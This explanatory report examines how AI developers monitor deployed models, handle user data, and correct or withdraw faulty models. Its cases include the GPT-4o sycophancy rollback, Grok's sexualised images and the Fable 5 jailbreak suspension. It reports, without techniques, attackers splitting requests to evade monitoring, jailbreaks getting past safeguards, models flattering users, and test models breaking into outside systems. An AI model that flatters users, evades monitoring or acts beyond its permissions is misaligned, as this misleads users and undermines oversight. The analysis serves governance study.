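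Users and other outsiders sometimes report problems that automated systems miss. In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, which was running without its biological classifiers. The Next Web reported that Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out, but it had been open for several weeks. User reports are less useful when the user wanted the harmful answer or believes a false one, and scam victims usually don't know which model, if any, wrote the messages.

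In a threat-intelligence report, a developer describes misuse it has investigated so that other companies and governments can recognise the same methods. Anthropic's September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, in areas including hacking, fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns and biology. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is. All but one, a case of distillation, involved its less capable models. That may be a sign that the safeguards on Fable and Mythos work, but Fable had been public for less than three months by the end of August, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic detected.

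Usage studies show how people ordinarily use a model. Anthropic's Clio tool analyses conversations and reports combined patterns, so outsiders can learn what people use Claude for without reading their conversations. Researchers can also ask users for consent, as they did for WildChat, a public dataset of ChatGPT conversations. Combined figures tend to hide rare events. If 1 in 100,000 conversations is dangerous, a study of 1.5 million would contain about 15, probably too few to stand out as a group. People with something to hide are also unlikely to volunteer their conversations.

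Public incident databases collect cases from many companies. The AI Incident Database, for example, holds OpenAI's letter about Tumbler Ridge. Where no law requires a company to report an incident, an entry depends on someone noticing the harm, connecting it to an AI system and writing it up. A sudden death is much more likely to be reported this way than a gradual loss of confidence or skill. The databases also do not record how often people use each system without harm, so more entries for one model may only mean it has more users.

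### What companies document, and what they keep to themselves

The most detailed study of what developers share about the effects of their models is *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. In it, Pratt and Tanjaya identified four kinds of information that companies should share and examined public evidence from 12 model providers in November 2024. They rated adoption of a practice as low if up to three providers followed it, medium if four to six did, and high if seven or more did.

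| Information to share | A step with more adoption | A step with less adoption |
|---|---|---|
| How people use the model | Publishing combined usage statistics (low) | Building tools to share activity logs with trusted outsiders (none) |
| Effects on society | Disclosing funding and staff for research on those effects (high) | Reporting effects on jobs and the environment (low) |
| Incidents and rule-breaking | Monitoring for them (medium) | Reporting incidents systematically to a third party (none) |
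| User feedback | Having a way to give feedback (high) | Explaining what happens to it afterwards (low) |

Companies collected much more than they shared. Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress only where companies had a business reason for it, such as gathering feedback to train their models. The ratings are two years old and show only whether a company did something, not how well. OpenAI, Mistral, Stability AI and Inflection did not respond when asked to add information. Anthropic's figures on bans and appeals show that at least one company now publishes more than most did then.

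Pratt and Tanjaya would divide the work among several groups. Companies that build apps on a model are often in the best position to collect information on its use, because they deal with the users. The model's developer can then combine the information from many apps and publish the results. Some details, such as the full account of a flaw that exposes personal data, should go only to trusted organisations. Researchers need access to study the effects independently, and governments should build the systems for collecting incident reports.

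They give five reasons why little of this happens. There are no agreed definitions or templates, and nobody has settled who is responsible, so each organisation can say the job belongs to another. Privacy law and contracts restrict what companies may pass on. A company that publishes its problems may help its competitors or invite lawsuits. There is no central database backed by industry and governments, like the one US road safety officials use to collect samples of crash reports. Once people can download a model, its use spreads across organisations its developer may never hear from.

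Better templates would help with the first of these problems but would do little about lawsuits and competitors. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest that governments consider making some disclosures compulsory to address these two, as the EU has done for large online platforms. Many of the same problems remained in March 2026, when Rao and colleagues reported that people across the industry agreed that monitoring was needed. They also found that good methods and even common terms were still at an early stage, and that companies shared too little about incidents.

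### Downloaded models and other companies' apps

A developer cannot monitor downloaded copies of its model, but it can count downloads, read public discussions and ask the companies that host the model for reports. Pratt and Tanjaya also suggest that developers build hidden fingerprints into open models so that investigators can trace where a model or its output came from. A fingerprint could help after somebody has found suspicious material, but it would not alert anyone to a private conversation. A determined user may also be able to remove it by training the model further.

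A developer that offers its model through an API sees only part of how the model is used. It receives the requests that an app sends, but may not know who typed them or what the app does with the answers. When a user runs into a problem, the app's maker has to recognise it and report it before the developer can investigate. The maker may not want to share its customers' data or admit to the problem.

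Attackers can also hide their identity by using someone else's account. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A developer might notice a sudden change in how such an account is used if it has kept some record of earlier use.

### Privacy and customers whose data is not kept

Many business customers have had zero data retention arrangements, under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing them. OpenAI leaves these customers' content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. Its automated systems can still check each exchange as it happens, but until recently they could not compare exchanges. This made it easier for an attacker to split a task across several requests, or to send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden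 prompt until one worked.

In June 2026 Anthropic ended the arrangement for Mythos-class models, including Fable, and began keeping all prompts and responses for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff cannot normally read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can in controlled circumstances, for example when an automated system flags possible harm. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic admitted in August that the policy would be unpopular and might hurt its business, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

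Customers had strong reasons to object. Banks and hospitals hold information about other people, who never agreed to let an AI company store it. Any store of sensitive conversations can attract thieves, and a court or government may demand access to it. False alarms strengthen the objection because, without a second check, reviewers in the example above would read about 100 innocent conversations for every dangerous one. Some people might also avoid asking about their health or legal troubles if they thought a stranger could read the question.

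The people whom hackers and fraudsters target also have privacy to protect, and in several of Anthropic's cases criminals stole hundreds of thousands of personal records. A developer that keeps no record of past requests may be unable to find out how an attack happened or which accounts took part.

OpenAI and Anthropic now want to keep automated monitoring while giving customers control of the data. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system in which the customer either stores the content or holds the only keys to it. Software looks for patterns across related exchanges, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system after what *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described as pushback from businesses. According to The Stack,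 customers still have to store data that Anthropic's software can monitor, but they can keep it in their own cloud accounts. They can also choose fully automated review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

This largely addresses the worry about strangers reading private conversations, but it makes investigation harder. If most alarms are false, a developer that sees only an alarm's type and severity has little basis for deciding whether to close an account. An honest customer can investigate the alarm and share what it finds, which should work well when an employee or intruder is to blame. But a customer that is itself planning an attack has good reason to refuse, and the developer must then either act without seeing the evidence or let the customer continue.

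Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1. Less than three weeks earlier, the company had called it essential to close the gap that it now temporarily accepted for those customers. People with personal accounts did not get the same choice. Anthropic already kept their conversations, and OpenAI's new system does not cover its consumer plans.

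## Correcting, restricting or withdrawing a released model

When a developer finds a dangerous fault in a model already in use, it has to decide how much of the service to withdraw, from whom and how quickly. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out a plan for making these decisions, with a structure based on how cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins. The plan covers only models whose developer controls access, because nobody could enforce most of the restrictions on downloaded copies.

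A developer may need such a plan even after thorough testing, because a model can become more dangerous after launch. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company lets customers send more prompts per hour. This makes user-built AI agents practical for the first time, and a political group uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. Several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other protections, it lifts the limit again.

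### The four stages

The developer prepares before anything has gone wrong by listing the harms that could occur, deciding what evidence would trigger a correction and giving staff their roles. For biological weapons, the trigger might be evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Staff would then hold an emergency meeting and decide whether to move most users to an older model until they had fixed the problem.

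The plan must also specify who can act without approval. In another hypothetical case, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' prompts at one in the morning. An automatic rule cuts off all but essential customers once users mark more than 3% of answers unsatisfactory. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team shuts the model down without approval, as the company's plan allows. O'Brien and colleagues compare this kind of shared authority to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop production.

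Some faults do damage before people can meet to decide on a response. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. Automatic shutdowns can act faster, but a false alarm cuts off customers needlessly. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering some outputs, and a high one for withdrawing the model.

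During monitoring, the second stage, staff watch for the triggers and investigate alarms. Execution begins once they confirm a serious problem. They alert the authorities and any other developers whose models might have the same fault, then contain the damage and fix the cause. Closing the account of someone designing a pathogen contains the damage only if that person has not yet shared the design. Fixing the cause is worthwhile either way, because it stops the next person from using the model to do the same thing.

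Follow-up includes testing the repair (ideally with outsiders), telling customers what happened, and working out why earlier checks missed the problem. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, but they do not specify what a developer should have to show first.

### What each correction costs users

Most of the corrections below come from the paper's list, which runs from limits on individual users to full shutdown.

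| Correction | Example | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Block users | Close an account or bar a group | Innocent people lose access if the developer makes a mistake |
| Allow only approved users | Keep hospitals connected and cut off the public | Everyone who has not been vetted loses access |
| Limit how often people use the model | Cap prompts per hour | Heavy users wait, and automated services may stop |
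| Filter outputs | Block text that resembles malware | Some harmless requests fail |
| Remove a feature | Turn off web browsing or shorten the inputs a model accepts | Apps that need the feature break |
| Retrain the model | Train it not to help with pathogen design | It may get worse at related harmless work |
| Restrict uses | Ban the model from high-stakes settings | Customers in those settings need another system |
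| Return to an earlier version | Undo the latest update | Users lose its improvements |
| Withdraw the model | Remove it from every product | Everyone loses it, and services built on it may fail |

A developer can combine these measures, for example by letting outside auditors keep using the full model while the public gets a restricted one. Narrower corrections usually require the developer to know more. It has to identify the accounts misusing the model to block only those, which is harder when people reach the model through another company's app. It has to understand what caused the harm to remove only the dangerous feature. A developer that knows neither may have to withdraw the whole model, at least until it finds out.

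Withdrawing the model from most users may not be enough either. In a third hypothetical case, a company considers letting approved customers keep access but decides against it, because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts.

### Why days matter

The number of harmful events depends on how often people attempt something, how often they succeed, and how long the problem lasts:

harmful events = attempts per day × success rate × days until the developer detects and fixes the problem

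With 1,000 attempts a day and a success rate of 0.5%, a problem that lasts seven days causes 35 harmful events. Fixing it in one day would reduce the total to five.

A quick partial fix can achieve most of this. If the developer adds a filter after one day that cuts the success rate to 0.1%, and the full repair still takes until day seven, five events occur on the first day and six over the next six days, for a total of 11.

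Delay does more harm if a method spreads. If there are 1,000 attempts on the first day and the daily number doubles, the total reaches 127,000 after a week and causes 635 harmful events. A fix after one day would still have limited the harmful events to five.

The formula treats all events as equally bad, which works better for fraud than for weapons. If the first success gives someone a usable pathogen design, they still have it whether the developer fixes the fault on day two or day seven. For such harms, the developer has to rely much more on keeping the success rate low before launch.

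A developer cannot stop people from using weights they have already downloaded. Five harmful events a day add up to 1,825 in a year, and the total keeps growing for as long as people use the copies. Use may decline as better models appear, but the developer does not control when. A larger share of harmful attempts may also succeed as people remove the safeguards. The same is true of stolen weights, so a single theft can leave a company unable to correct a model it kept private.

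### Three cases compared

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each had to correct or withdraw a widely available model since April 2025.

| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, early 2026 | Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily | Users made sexualised images of real people, including children | A US order, after researchers at Amazon got past some safeguards |
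| Detection | OpenAI, from early use and feedback | Users, journalists and outside researchers | Amazon, then the US government |
| Time to first correction | About three days | Well over a week | Hours after the order and three days after launch |
| Later correction | Full return to the previous version after about five days | Further limits on 14 January, which reporters found did not stop the images | New safeguard, with the model back after 19 days |
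| What the company disclosed | A short notice, then a detailed account of the causes | Brief announcements of new limits | A statement the same day, then a timeline and some test results |

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

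By Sunday OpenAI knew from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and this reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it started returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI could have stopped the update before launch. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests had looked good and a small group of trial users had liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion, and it sided with the trial users. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because people often enjoy being agreed with.

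A similar problem probably helped cause the fault. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check.

Willison (2025), a software developer who had called OpenAI's first notice "relatively thin", welcomed the longer account and compared it to a good engineering report on a service outage. OpenAI did not estimate how many conversations the fault had affected or say whether anyone had been harmed. It promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch even when other measurements looked good, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra for such problems in September 2026. It also admitted that it had not announced the April update in advance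 because it had expected the change to be subtle, so users who noticed a difference had no way of knowing that the model had changed.

This fault was fairly easy to correct because the update had caused it, the previous version was still available and familiar, and users lost little by going back.

### Grok's sexualised images

People can use Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, by posting requests to its account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs of real women and children, for example by removing their clothes. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. That is an average of at least 200,000 a day, so each day of delay in restricting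 Grok allowed a great deal of further harm.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached a higher total by counting men and children too. It used AI to help analyse a sample of 20,000 images and judged 65% of them sexualised, which implies about 3 million overall, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group estimated that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children.

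Anyone could detect this without special access because Grok posted the images in public. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, drew on more than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests that the group collected itself. Two days earlier, Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted a post from Grok's account admitting "lapses in safeguards" and promising urgent fixes. The account belongs to a chatbot, so the post may not have been a considered statement by the company.

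The first restriction came on 9 January, when xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. In terms of the formula, this reduced the number of attempts but not the success rate. Paying users are easier to identify, which may have discouraged some of them, but anyone willing to pay could still make the images.

On 14 January X tried to reduce the success rate as well. According to DW, it announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and said these measures applied to subscribers too. It also blocked some kinds of image in certain locations.

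Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine of the agency's reporters then tested the chatbot. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of their 55 prompts (82%), and for 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round five days later. In many cases the reporters had told it that the person in the picture had not consented or would be humiliated. Malwarebytes noted that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. These results show that Grok's restrictions failed in the situations where they mattered most, and that other companies had safeguards that worked on the same requests. They do not measure how many such images ordinary users were still making, because the reporters had designed their prompts as cases of abuse.

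In the UK, the regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom asked, among other things, whether X had assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service, according to Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026). The case was still open in October, when Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported. By then X had tightened its age checks, after Ofcom found that some people who had not proved their age could still see pornography on the site.

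X seems to have done little of the preparation that O'Brien and colleagues recommend. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of the company's three annual risk reports under EU law assessed Grok. She also cites internal documents that reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, the chatbot had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. Vergnolle argues that the company deliberately removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed and edginess. If she is right, a better incident plan would not have helped much, because such a plan only works if the developer regards the output as a fault before outsiders complain.

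### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States.

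The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed ways to check their users' nationality.

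The government thought the jailbreak was serious. Administration officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models, according to Freifeld's Reuters report on the letter. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

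Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few simple, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. Later that month, Anthropic tested whether other models could find the flaws, and three less capable ones did, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration of an attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

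The public evidence mostly supports Anthropic. The company named the models it had tested, while the officials quoted by Fox Business and Axios gave no test results. Freifeld reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. The outcome also fits Anthropic's account better, because the government lifted its controls after the company trained a classifier to block the specific technique in Amazon's report. That would have been a weak remedy if the full abilities of Mythos had been exposed.

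However, Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers had demonstrated. It shows that these results added little marginal risk beyond what attackers could already do, but not how much more a determined attacker might have got from Fable with the same method. Anthropic's first statement also mentioned only the discovery of flaws, and the company disclosed the attack code 18 days later.

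The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had responded. One source told Fox Business that the company had dismissed the government's first warning. A source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before launch and approved its release. Nobody appears to have agreed in advance what evidence would justify withdrawing the model or who would judge that evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the industry has no common way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and proposes a scale.

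On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick said the decision followed an evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so users who had lost Fable for 19 days because of the jailbreak faced more interruptions when it returned. Anthropic did not say how many more requests the classifier flagged.

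Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Because it made these promises alongside the repair, outsiders cannot tell which of them the government considered necessary for Fable's return.

### Dependence and fallback plans

A model becomes harder to withdraw as more people rely on it. In 2016, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of release, and in 2022, Meta removed Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for other companies to build much on it. They expected developers to become less willing to withdraw models that many other services used. A sudden shutdown can break those services, and in some industries that could cause deaths.

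The number of users a model has is a poor measure of how much they depend on it. In its objection to the order, Anthropic stressed that Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people, but the model had been out for three days, and most of these people had managed without it the week before. A sudden withdrawal may be far more dangerous for a single hospital that has used the same model for two years to sort urgent messages.

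Developers also have commercial reasons not to withdraw a model. A developer that does so loses money straight away, and its customers may move to a less careful rival. If the rival's model has the same fault, the harm will continue. The developer may also owe refunds or have signed contracts that promise a certain level of uptime. O'Brien and colleagues recommend emergency exceptions in these contracts, so that a company is not under pressure to bring back a dangerous model.

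Their main remedy is a fallback plan that the developer and its customers agree on before anything goes wrong. A customer might switch to an older model, to ordinary software or to human staff. Customers whose work affects people's safety would hear about the problem first, and might keep limited access while others lost it. The developer could require such plans in its contracts.

A fallback plan makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. Suppose a developer suspects a fault that would do $100 million of harm if it is real, and withdrawing the model would cost customers $50 million. On these figures alone, withdrawal makes sense only if the fault is more than 50% likely to be real. If fallback plans cut the cost to $10 million, the threshold falls to 10%. The developer could then act days earlier, while still investigating.

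Users of GPT-4o and Fable could return to an older model. But an older model can have the same fault as its replacement, or a different one, as Anthropic's prompt injection tests of Fable 5.1 showed. A developer therefore needs to test the fallback model too. It also needs enough computing power to run that model for all users at once.

Human staff can serve as a fallback only if they are still employed and have kept up their skills. A company that has cut its customer service team from 200 people to 20 cannot rebuild it quickly. For some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that limiting the use of AI in the first place may be safer than relying on a fallback.

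## Where developers agree and where they differ

In spring 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, researchers at GovAI asked experts how companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks) should manage its risks. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that 51 of the 92 people invited replied. Twenty-five of them worked at AI companies, and most of the rest came from universities and civil society.

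The respondents rated 50 statements about good practice from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Almost all (98%) agreed that companies should assess the risks of powerful models before deploying them, and nobody disagreed. Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits, red-teaming and restrictions on use each had 98% support too. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement.

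| What companies should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Monitor deployed systems and how people use them | 1.7 |
| Pause development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Release powerful models in stages | 1.3 |
| Keep powerful models' weights closed unless they can show that opening them is safe enough | 1.3 |
| Treat internal deployment like external deployment | 1.0 |
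| Notify a government before deployment | 0.9 |
| Avoid deploying models far more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Notify other AI companies before deployment | 0.4 |

Company staff gave the whole list a higher average score than academics did (1.54 compared with 1.16). They gave lower scores to pausing development (1.4, compared with 1.9 from everyone else) and notifying governments (0.5, compared with 1.5 from academics), but were more supportive of letting researchers from rival companies examine a model before launch. None of these differences on single practices was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with groups this small.

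### Agreement on practices, silence on the bar

The most popular statement, supported by 98% of the experts, was that companies should take "extensive measures to identify, analyze, and evaluate risks" before deployment. Two people can agree with that and still want opposite decisions. Suppose two developers take these measures with the same model, and both estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that it will enable a catastrophic attack. One releases the model because it accepts any risk below 1 in 1,000, while the other withholds it because it accepts nothing above 1 in a million.

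Two of the 50 statements concerned how much risk is acceptable when releasing a model. One was that companies should publish the level of risk they are willing to take, and the other was that they should justify the remaining risk when they publish their assessments. Both are about disclosure, and Schuett and colleagues did not ask what level of risk should be acceptable. When they invited respondents to add practices to the list, one suggestion was that companies involve the public in deciding that level.

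Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement, and wrote that the "why", "how" and "when" of each practice were still open. They also chose the experts and probably favoured people they knew. The respondents gave personal views that did not bind their employers. The survey is therefore good evidence that people in the field supported the same steps in 2023, but it tells us almost nothing about how much risk any company would accept.

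### Two early templates

Companies had begun writing shared lists a year before the survey. In June 2022 three makers of language models, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, issued a joint statement, published in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). It has three principles: prohibit misuse, reduce unintentional harm and work with other groups. Under the first, a company publishes rules for users and enforces them, for example by limiting how many requests people can send, filtering content, approving apps before launch and watching for unusual activity. Under the second, it tests the model and documents known weaknesses. The third includes sharing what it has learned about safety and misuse.

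Anthropic, Google and Microsoft commented in support of the statement. The three companies that wrote it called the practices preliminary and said they came from experience with APIs, but hoped that developers of open models would find them useful too. Most of the statement is about how to run a model that a company has already decided to offer, and it gives no conditions under which a developer should withhold one.

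The Partnership on AI went further in 2023 by matching duties to the kind of model and the kind of release. In the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a developer looks up its combination and gets a checklist, with more demands on more capable models and wider releases. For a frontier model behind an API, the baseline includes:

- forecasting the model's abilities before development and publishing the planned tests
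- testing the model internally and letting outside researchers test it
- red-teaming it and addressing the risks found
- monitoring it after launch and notifying regulators and partners of critical incidents
- setting criteria for restricting the model to fewer uses, suspending it for repairs or retiring it permanently

This covers nearly the whole release process, including the corrections that the 2022 statement left out. But the developer writes both the criteria and the guidelines on when not to release a model. The Partnership acknowledged that baseline practices for incident reporting were still emerging and that nobody had yet worked out how to make outside audits robust.

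For open models, the Partnership on AI divides the duties among the developer, companies that adapt the model, services that host it, and app makers. It also suggests that developers judge open models by a stricter standard than closed ones, because they can do less to limit harm once an open model is released. The comparison is sensible, but developers can't use it to decide whether to publish a particular set of weights until someone has set the standard for closed models.

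### The Seoul commitments

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies were to publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

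Sixteen companies initially signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four joined later. The UK government's page for the commitments records the last additions in February 2025. Twelve of the 20 had published frameworks by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia published its framework after the other 11, since an older copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among the companies without one.

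In December 2025, METR listed six companies that had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. On a strict count, 60% of the signatories did what they had promised, some of them late.

The published frameworks overlap a good deal. METR found that 11 of the 12 include measures to protect model weights from theft, and nine include capability thresholds. The other three companies did not necessarily break their Seoul commitment, because a company can define intolerable risk in some other way. But the Seoul text lets each company choose its own thresholds, so even if all 20 companies had complied in full, each would have had its own standard for release.

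The promise not to proceed has also weakened. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is one example. All four companies have published frameworks, so counting published frameworks overstates how much of the Seoul agreement survives.

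### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, a day after OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Several of these companies had recently disclosed that models under test had broken into outside systems, as Infosecurity Magazine noted. Under the accord, every company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

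1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems unprompted.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

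The companies with the most developed policies already had parts of the accord in place. OpenAI had a board committee for safety, and an outside firm reviewed whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. The accord's contribution is that Meta, Nvidia and xAI have now publicly accepted the same structure.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no penalties and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model, as Outlook India pointed out. It also does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could eventually fill that gap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump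 says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The audit also does not set a common standard for release. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Suppose one company intends its filter to stop 90% of requests for help with a cyberattack and another intends its filter to stop 99.9%. If both filters work as designed, both companies pass, although the first filter lets through 100 times as many requests.

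### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron of France gathered governments, companies and researchers to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI systems. They promised to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository, and to improve early warnings about serious incidents, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

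Developers committed to telling the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks, helping qualified independent experts evaluate the models, building ways to shut the models down, and strengthening internal oversight. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm.

A public repository would be an advance, because outsiders now have to compare system cards that report different tests in different ways. But the French presidency's announcement gives no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no common limits on risk.

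According to the same article, six countries signed, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US treasury secretary attended the meeting. Google and Meta had agreed at the White House to accept outside auditors, so not signing in Paris does not mean they reject outside review altogether.

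Signing a commitment doesn't always mean a company has followed through. The French company Mistral signed at Seoul, but METR still listed its framework as missing in December 2025. Mistral also joined the Paris Call.

### Three safety frameworks compared

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the most complete statements of how leading developers make release decisions. This section compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which the company is rewriting, and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

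| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, misaligned models, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned models |
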